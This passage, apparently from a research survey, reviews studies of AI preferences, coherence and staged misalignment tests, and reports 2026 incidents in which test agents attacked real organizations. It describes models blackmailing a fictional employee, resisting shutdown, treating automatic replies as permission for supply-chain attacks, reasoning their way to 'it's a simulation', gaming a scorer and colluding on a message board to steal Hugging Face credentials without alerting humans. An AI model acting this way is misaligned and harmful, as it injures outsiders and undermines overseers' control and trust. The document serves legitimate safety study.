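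Later training can reverse the trend. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) examined five Qwen models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, all trained with human feedback, and found that the larger ones resisted sycophancy more strongly. Two 4-billion-parameter models from different generations scored 13.1 and 6.4 on its measure of resistance, and the higher score nearly matched that of a 7-billion-parameter model.

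*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied a similar behaviour, giving in when a user pushes back, in five Qwen and three Llama models. The behaviour emerged abruptly with size in Qwen and gradually in Llama. The paper concludes that capability alone doesn't explain it, and that training data or later training substantially shapes it.

Other values show no trend. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared sizes within three model families, including Qwen 3 models from 8 to 235 billion parameters. It found no systematic relationship between a model's size and its endorsement of limits on human rights.

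*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models' answers to moral dilemmas were closer to people's answers. The distance was proportional to size^(−0.10), so it fell by about 21% with each tenfold increase in parameters. The trend remained after the study allowed for differences between model families and for general progress over time. If it held, a model a million times larger would be about a quarter as far from human judgment. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can predict what people would consider right without caring about them.

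### Whether preferences fit together

A model could give risky answers to unrelated questions without having anything like a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders.

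Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average value *m* and a spread *s*, chosen to match the model's answers as closely as possible. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*m*ₓ − *m*ᵧ) / √(*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *z*. If *x* has an average value one unit higher than *y* and both spreads are 1, the model should pick *x* about 76% of the time. If the choices were arbitrary, no set of values would predict them well.

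The formula fitted more capable models better, and their choices contained fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Those models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as an expected utility maximizer would, and to valuing a situation by where it was likely to lead. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

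These results suggest that more capable models resemble the idealized agents of the theorems more closely. But they did not favor power more. Models' preferences were moderately aligned with gaining power peacefully, regardless of capability. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining it by force, though there were exceptions. They also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. That fits Bostrom's claim that agents have a reason to keep their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

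More capable models also had more similar preferences, probably because they learned from much the same text. Developers who use similar data and methods may produce models with only a narrow range of goals, even though the orthogonality thesis holds that an intelligent system could have almost any goal.

The study measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and compared models from different developers, so it can't isolate the effect of size. Some of the increase in consistency may also come from better reading comprehension. A weak model that answers "A" whatever the options are will seem to have no preference once their order changes. A stronger model will seem to have one because it reads both options, even if it is no more goal-directed.

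### How the models weigh human lives

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They calculated these exchange rates by fitting the formula *a* × ln(*N*) + *b* to the value the model placed on saving *N* people from a country.

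This method can turn a small bias into a large exchange rate. Suppose *a* is the same for two countries and *b* differs by 2.3. If *a* is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth ten in the other. If *a* is 0.5, it is worth about a hundred. A lower *a* means the model's preferences depend less on the number of people saved, so it takes many more lives to offset the same bias.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. The model ranked the countries unequally when every answer favoured one country or the other, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when that option was added. Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely creates such preferences. They also found that several leading models changed their answers when the response options appeared in reverse order, often by more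 than the typical difference between people from different countries. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) also found inconsistent moral preferences when it sampled several phrasings of a question instead of one.

The neutral answers make it hard to believe that GPT-4o has a fixed exchange rate between nationalities that it would apply everywhere. They don't prove that it is unbiased, because developers train models to treat people equally, and a biased person might also tick "no preference". Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence that a model answers one kind of question consistently than that its answers predict what it would do in other situations.

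### From preferences to behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They measured the preferences of seven models using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The fitted values predicted about 94% of the choices held out for testing.

They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. A panel of other models compared the entries without seeing the promise. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

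When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to do well, the models' work won 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell when they did. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the work got worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against work done without a promise. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes, so a deliberately trained value seems to have affected behaviour where the measured preferences didn't.

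This is good evidence against treating a ranking of outcomes as a set of motives. But a model might still act on a preference when choosing between actions, even if the preference doesn't lead it to write a better essay. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models choices between actions with uncertain results. The preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

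Models can also show a bias that they deny having. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked each model twice whether to replace an AI system, once with the model as the system in use and once with it as the possible replacement. A model favoured itself if it recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second. This bias was strongest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2%, which left little else to base the decision on.

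A model saying it wants power is therefore weak evidence that it would seek power, and the steady answers of the Qwen2.5 models are equally weak evidence that larger models wouldn't seek it. Researchers need to see what models do when an action would serve a goal.

### Consistent and erratic mistakes

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, meaning that a single goal describes their behaviour less well. He called this the "hot mess" theory. He had one group of people rank animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, though, and a simple animal may seem coherent because it does so little.

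Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models by splitting their errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an erratic part, called variance. Suppose someone asks an AI four times to heat a room to 20 degrees. The total error is the average squared distance of its settings from 20. The bias is the distance from 20 to the average setting, and the variance is the average squared distance of the settings from their own average. Then

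error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For four different AIs, it might look like this:

| Four settings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 21, 21, 25, 25 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 20, 20, 22, 22 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

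The AI in the last row varies less in its settings than the one in the third row, and is more incoherent only because its bias is so much lower. A larger model may become more incoherent by this measure while making fewer erratic mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming and questions about AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and adapted the formula to each task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent but about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced incoherence in all but Sonnet 4.

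The effect of model size on coherence depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate on every group. Their errors became more coherent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

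These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who only asked models to choose between "A" and "B". Larger models can be more consistent on short, easy questions and still be erratic on long, hard tasks. A task that is hard for one model may be easy for the next, so it is unclear whether AI systems in everyday use will become more coherent. That depends on whether people give them harder work faster than they improve.

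Bias in these tests also isn't the same as having a goal, and variance isn't the same as lacking one. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question may have a misconception. An agent entirely devoted to one goal might guess differently each time if it didn't know the answer. The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues didn't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that if it had, bias from the badly chosen target could dominate as models improved. The argument that AI will harm people for its own ends is mostly about that case, so the study is weaker evidence against it than its headline result suggests.

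### How an erratic system would harm people

An erratic theorem prover might cut off a hospital's electricity by mistake. Its next attempt at the same task would probably go differently, and it would have no reason to hide the mistake or stop anyone from fixing it. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents. They could still be deadly, and they would become more common as people used more copies of the system. If one task in a million went badly wrong, a million copies each doing ten tasks a day would cause about ten accidents daily.

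A prover that wanted the hospital's electricity would try another route if the first one failed. Its actions would build on each other, and copies that shared the goal could work together. The argument from instrumental convergence depends on this kind of persistence, because taking control of a power grid requires a long series of steps toward one goal. A system that loses track of its goal during long tasks is much less likely to succeed. This is somewhat reassuring about current models, but less so about future ones, because AI systems have been completing longer and longer tasks.

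Running more copies could also make a system more consistent. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If a hundred copies of the third AI in the table averaged their settings, and their errors were independent, the variance would fall from 4 to 0.04 but bias² would still be 9, so nearly all the remaining error would be consistent. Averaging is often impractical when a system acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. It is much easier at the planning stage, when the copies can compare a hundred plans before carrying one out.

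## Staged experiments in which harming people serves a goal

Models' stated preferences have been a poor guide to how hard they will work for what they prefer. Some researchers therefore give a model a task and set up the situation so that harming someone would help complete it.

In most of these experiments, researchers give a model a task and some tools, such as an email account. People stand in the way of the task, and the researchers include a harmful way for the model to get past them. Nobody is at risk, because the people are fictional and a program (often another AI model) simulates the results of the tested model's actions.

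Suppose the theorem prover has to finish a proof by midnight, but an engineer plans to switch off its server at ten. The prover's inbox contains an embarrassing secret about her, and the prover threatens to reveal it unless she leaves the server on. The researchers can then rerun the scene without the planned shutdown. If the threats stop, they were a means of finishing the proof. If they continue, the cause might be malice, or the model might be treating a secret in a story as something that has to come up later.

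The researchers can also tell the prover that a real person would suffer. If it then stops, it was being careless before, but if it carries on, it gives that person little weight.

Comparisons like these can isolate what makes a model more or less likely to cause harm in one scene. They can't show how often such scenes arise in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scene to see whether the behaviour would occur. They could show an effect of scale only if the models differed in little besides size, but the best-known experiments compare commercial models that differ in many other ways.

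### Blackmail in a fictional company

The most influential of these studies, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), placed models in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an employee who might block its objective, after learning from an email that he was having an affair. In another, the model could protect itself by leaving someone to die. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or keep running.

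Anthropic varied two kinds of pressure. The model's assigned goal could conflict with the company's new direction, and the company could threaten to replace the model. This gives four conditions, which help to separate the possible explanations:

| | The company threatens replacement | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The goals conflict** | Either pressure could explain the harm, or both together | Only the assigned goal could explain it |
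| **The goals agree** | Only the threat could explain it | Neither could, so any harm comes from something else in the scene |

Models sometimes used blackmail when the only pressure was the threat of replacement. Many people read this as a sign of a survival motive. A purely instrumental agent, like Bostrom's agent with copies, would have less reason to resist a replacement that would carry on the same work. So the result suggests either some attachment to continuing or an imitation of the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, but the experiment doesn't show which.

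Explicit safety warnings in the instructions did not reliably stop the harmful behaviour, so the lack of a warning can't explain every case of it.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues object that the scenario was contrived. They point out that Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that it closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They think the experiment shows that models can behave harmfully, but gives relatively little evidence of how inclined they are to do so or how common such behaviour would be in the real world.

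They are right about how common it would be. But the harmless options were closed off because the argument for catastrophe is about what an agent does when harming people is the best remaining way to get what it wants. The experiment couldn't have tested that if harmless options had been available and the model had used them.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

A second group of experiments tests an old prediction, that a machine with a job to do will resist being switched off. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organization that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models a series of simple problems and told them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the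 shutdown to finish the task. The rates differed greatly between models and reached 97% in some conditions.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on whether models resisted shutdown. Palisade's earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes increasingly firm versions. In one, Palisade asked the model to please allow the shutdown even if it hadn't finished. In the next, Palisade told the model that it must, and in the last added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

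The placement of the shutdown instruction also mattered. Developers put their standing instructions in a "system prompt", which models are supposed to treat as more authoritative than a user's messages. Yet Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, offered a more ordinary explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out in Palisade's test and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

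Palisade's researchers agree that the models were trying to finish the task and showed no general drive to survive. The remaining disagreement is over whether clear instructions fully remove the behaviour, and Palisade's results suggest that this varies by model.

The DeepMind result counts against a survival instinct, but not against the claim that having a task gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. A model told to solve ten problems has a reason to stay on until it finishes the tenth. That is much less worrying than a lasting tendency to stay on whatever the task, but it is almost exactly Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot. The result shows that in Gemini this reason was weak enough for one clear sentence to outweigh it.

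The model may have had no instrumental reason to resist shutdown and instead been confused about which instruction took priority. Under either explanation, a clear order of priority should reduce resistance. An experiment could distinguish the two by keeping the shutdown instruction fixed and making the unfinished task more important. The model should then resist more often if it has an instrumental reason, but about as often as before if it is confused.

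*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) asks how much the Palisade results can support. It separates three claims:

- Some leading systems today resist shutdown in some situations.
- Without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably do so too.
- Some future systems will probably resist when what they are doing would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The experiments are evidence for the first claim, which is far from establishing the third. According to the paper, most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence *against* widespread resistance. Resistance also isn't always bad, since a system that runs a ventilator shouldn't stop because of a stray message.

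A program harms nobody by answering one more arithmetic question than it should, so these tests are better evidence about whether a goal creates an instrumental reason than about whether a model will harm someone because of it.

### GPT-6 Astra and targets outside the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulation in which an AI system had a reason to do something that would harm outsiders. The results, which AISI announced on 28 September 2026, concern supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install and trust.

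In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult cybersecurity challenges, each with a stated target. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In most scenarios, the model started from a summary of its earlier work, which listed only failed attempts. Its suggested next steps never included attacking anyone else's software.

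The main results come from 90 scenarios, each run five times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, never completed one, though the Institute tested it on fewer scenarios. The attacks included deceiving the people who maintained the software.

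The Institute had switched off OpenAI's separate filters for this kind of activity, which would probably have blocked much of it. The figures therefore show what the model tried to do rather than what a customer could expect to happen.

Astra often considered whether an attack was within the rules, and sometimes went ahead after classifying the target as off limits. It wrote that the attack would be harmless, that nothing explicitly forbade it, or that it had no other option. In the ten scenarios that had provoked it most in early testing, Astra asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic.

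An agent trying to hide its plans would be unlikely to ask permission first, but one that wanted to respect the answer wouldn't accept a canned reply as consent. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

Souly and colleagues then added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the same ten scenarios, attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). So most of the attacks depended on the model being able to interpret the rules loosely, though a few occurred even with the added sentence.

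### Why the Astra result doesn't measure scale

The rise from zero to 6.3% and then 29.2% may not be an effect of size, because the Institute compared successive products rather than large and small versions of one model. OpenAI could have changed the training data, the training methods and the amount of reasoning between releases, and two or three releases are too few to separate the effects of these changes from an effect of size.

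Ability is a further complication. A completed attack requires the model to try and also to succeed:

share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. Astra would then complete an attack in about 29% of runs and Sol in about 6%. These match the observed rates, so the models could differ this much in completed attacks even if they were equally inclined to attempt them.

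These success rates are made up, but the gap in ability is real. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a later test in which models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. Souly and colleagues also note that some runs used up their budget early in an attack, so the rates for completed attacks are lower bounds. Because Astra took a range of unauthorized actions more often than Sol did, inclination probably explains part of the difference, but nobody knows how much.

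OpenAI, by contrast, reports in its safety overview that in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to do things like delete data or get around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

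The two sets of results don't have to conflict, though OpenAI has an interest in its new product looking better than the old one. The Institute deliberately set up hard problems on which every permitted approach had failed. Astra might follow the rules better than Sol on ordinary work, but be more resourceful about getting around them when it can't otherwise do the work. A single overall score for a model's behavior would hide this difference. We would also expect this pattern from the argument about instrumental goals, because harmful means are only worth considering when harmless ones fall short.

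### Whether the scenarios create the behaviour

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at the Institute, compare research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without counting how often they would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

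They find the same faults in AI research: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hires a worker online and falsely tells him it is blind. People who repeat the story usually leave out that a researcher had suggested using the hiring site, and did the browsing because the model couldn't.

The simulation with Astra avoids some of these faults. The Institute counted runs, compared two versions of the instructions, and checked whether the prompts had encouraged attacks. But the Institute used a language model to write the scenarios, and gave it instructions describing the kinds of situation likely to bring out the behaviour. The 29.2% is therefore a rate for scenarios written with attacks in mind, and it would be a mistake to expect a similar rate in everyday use.

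Another criticism is that the models' behavior seems menacing because of the story built around it. In shutdown tests, a model gets two conflicting instructions and wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues say that a model told to recommend one dessert, then told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and that nobody would call this a threat to humanity.

This is a good argument against inferring a sinister motive, but it is less good as reassurance. People need the off switch to work even when another instruction conflicts with it, and a model that treated shutdown as a trivial choice would be unsafe even if it had no real motive.

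They also compare models to actors. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't reveal an actor's own desires or predict what he will do after the play. Language models can take on many roles, so a model that blackmails someone in a story about a ruthless company may only be playing its part. However, an actor knows when he is performing, while a model that a company has given real tools could play the same part in a situation that resembles the story and blackmail a real person.

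The remaining problem is that models may recognize a test. In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues doubted that they did. The evidence at the time was that models could sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. Summerfield and colleagues compared this to a program that can distinguish photographs of rooms from photographs of gardens but can't detect whether its own computer is indoors. By September 2026 the evidence was more direct, because Astra was writing about whether parts of its own surroundings were real.

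A model that recognizes a test could distort the results in either direction. It may attack because it thinks its victims are fictional, or hold back because it suspects someone is grading its conduct. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may have driven some of Astra's attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning.

A model's belief that nobody is real is a weaker excuse for harmful behaviour because that belief is unreliable. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked real people whom it had described as part of the exercise (see the next section). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, add that some models say they are in a simulation even when customers are using them. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was being tested.

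### Telling a model who would be hurt

To find out why Mythos 5 had done this, Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the moment just before the attack. A model can't process the whole record of a long task at once, so the record is periodically replaced with a summary. They edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person who maintained the software was a real person who was not part of the test. Then they let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would do harm.

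After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would hurt someone. It still kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 edits in place.

They then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but the other 22 are just as informative. The prohibition changed the model's actions most of the time, whereas learning that a real person would be hurt had changed only what it said. The added sentence had a similar effect on Astra, and so did a clear order of priority in the shutdown tests.

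These models mostly needed a rule to stop them from harming people, whereas a system that cared much about people would need only to know that its actions would harm them. This fits disregard for people better than malice, since a malicious model would have little reason to stop when told to, and the attacks all served the assigned task. A developer who relies on rules therefore has to think of the right ones in advance.

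Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, so it may never have believed the information, but its reasons were poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the software came with a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning, all of which led to the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. If the model had only been confused, some of its mistakes should have led to the opposite conclusion. The researchers suggest that it was engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let the task continue.

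Often there was no reasoning about harm to examine. Across the models they studied, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. (What a model writes while reasoning may not reflect everything that affects its choice, so silence on the subject is not proof that harm played no part.)

In the blackmail scenario, the threat is useful because the victim is afraid of it, so his distress is part of the means. By contrast, most of the damage from a supply-chain attack is of no use to a model whose only goal is to finish its task. Neither case requires the model to have anyone's suffering as a goal. Both are possible for a model that gives people some weight, but less than it gives the task.

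### More capable models, more harm or less

Six of the seven models in the replayed scene frequently attacked while saying, when asked, that this would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. It is newer than the other Claude models in the comparison, so this result could be a sign that developers are fixing the problem. But its reasoning mentioned more often that someone might be testing it, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left Astra out of this comparison because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

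GPT-5.5 was among the six, although it had never completed an attack in the Astra simulation. The replayed scene began after Mythos 5 had chosen its victim and prepared the attack, whereas in the Astra scenarios the model had to come up with the idea itself. GPT-5.5 may be willing to continue an attack that it wouldn't have thought of, or couldn't have carried out from the beginning. If so, its lack of completed attacks in Astra partly reflects limited ability, and a more capable model with the same regard for people would have a worse record.

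The results don't show that capability generally makes models more or less harmful. OpenAI's newer models attacked more often in the Institute's simulation but overstepped less often in the company's own tests, while the newest Claude model attacked least and may have been the most suspicious. Capability has a clearer effect on whether a model that attempts an attack can finish it, since Astra could complete attacks that Sol could not.

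## What AI agents did to outsiders in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each discovered that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real people or organizations. These incidents avoid one of the main objections to staged experiments, because nobody designed them to see whether a model would harm someone. However, the conditions were uncontrolled, and we have to infer the agents' motives from their actions and written reasoning.

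### A test that many agents couldn't pass

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other.

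Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed once they had found a way to communicate. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task realized on 8 July that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared system, and asked them for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about the test, and believed that a scorer would check how each agent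 had obtained its flag. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of earlier test runs that might show how the scorer worked. One agent found working login credentials on 10 July and shared them with the others. By the next afternoon, most messages on the board were about the attack. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

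According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face users' datasets. They also obtained a limited amount of the company's data and credentials for its internal systems, and downloaded four private collections of its code. In addition, the agents stored files in the account of someone who used a different service and took over a server that another company's customer was renting.

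Hugging Face had to contain the attack without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

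METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
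| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to METR, about 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's account seems more likely, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. On either account, the agents wanted to pass the test.

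These counts are approximate. METR had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning, and didn't have time to check the results closely. Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

The agents generally knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers and decided not to use it, though it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One noted that the attack was out of scope and reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found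 only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

The agents don't seem to have acted out of malice. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents seem to have given some weight to Hugging Face's interests, but much more to passing the test.

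The agents were far more considerate of each other than of outsiders. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that other agents could learn from the results. One agreed to end its run early, though it could have worked for much longer, reasoning that its own prospects were probably close to zero. Another worried that it might be unfair to keep a discovery from agents with deadlines. Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs would mostly be interested in each other fits these agents fairly well, but that interest did nothing to protect Hugging Face. A likely explanation for their consideration of each other is that OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents.

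### Whether this was resource acquisition

The agents acquired several things that Bostrom argues almost any agent would have a reason to want: internet access, other people's credentials and computing power, and administrator control of a system inside OpenAI. They also developed and shared tools. Some of this went beyond any immediate need. One agent thought that general capabilities could be useful to its peers, which is close to Bostrom's reason for expecting agents to collect resources.

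In other respects the agents' behaviour was narrower. One of the main coordinators treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the machines running the test. It seemed to stop pursuing the attack when other agents found no connection, though METR notes that the record ends soon afterwards and the agent may have run out of time. Bostrom's list also includes survival, yet some agents gave it up. This is evidence against a general instinct to survive, but it doesn't contradict Bostrom, because an agent that expects to fail whatever it does has little reason to keep running.

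The attack can't show that very different goals lead to the same instrumental goals, because all the agents had nearly the same goal. OpenAI's account of earlier training is better evidence for that:

- In May, an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some files it needed, and tried to break through to the internet.
- A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database searched for it on Hugging Face with a stranger's credentials.
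- Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the tools it had didn't offer that setting. It took control of the machine and changed the time.

None of these tasks called for hacking, yet all three agents sought access that OpenAI hadn't meant them to have. This is a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence predicts. But OpenAI picked these examples from a review of millions of runs, and each agent sought access for a single task.

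We would learn more from seeing whether agents keep acquiring access after they have what they need. We can't learn this from the Hugging Face attack, because the agents hadn't yet found a way to fool the scorer they imagined when a large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. An AI system could therefore end up with more power than it had sought, because others had collected it earlier.

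### Three companies and a software maintainer

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models' task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test had left them with access.

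| Model | What it did to outsiders | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data | Recognized in every run that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials it took from a security company to get further into that company's systems | Reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
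| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its account.

Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a service it needed to publish its software. They all failed, and it found a free alternative. The task had nothing to do with money, but the model sought only enough to pay for one service, and it did without the money once it had another way to publish.

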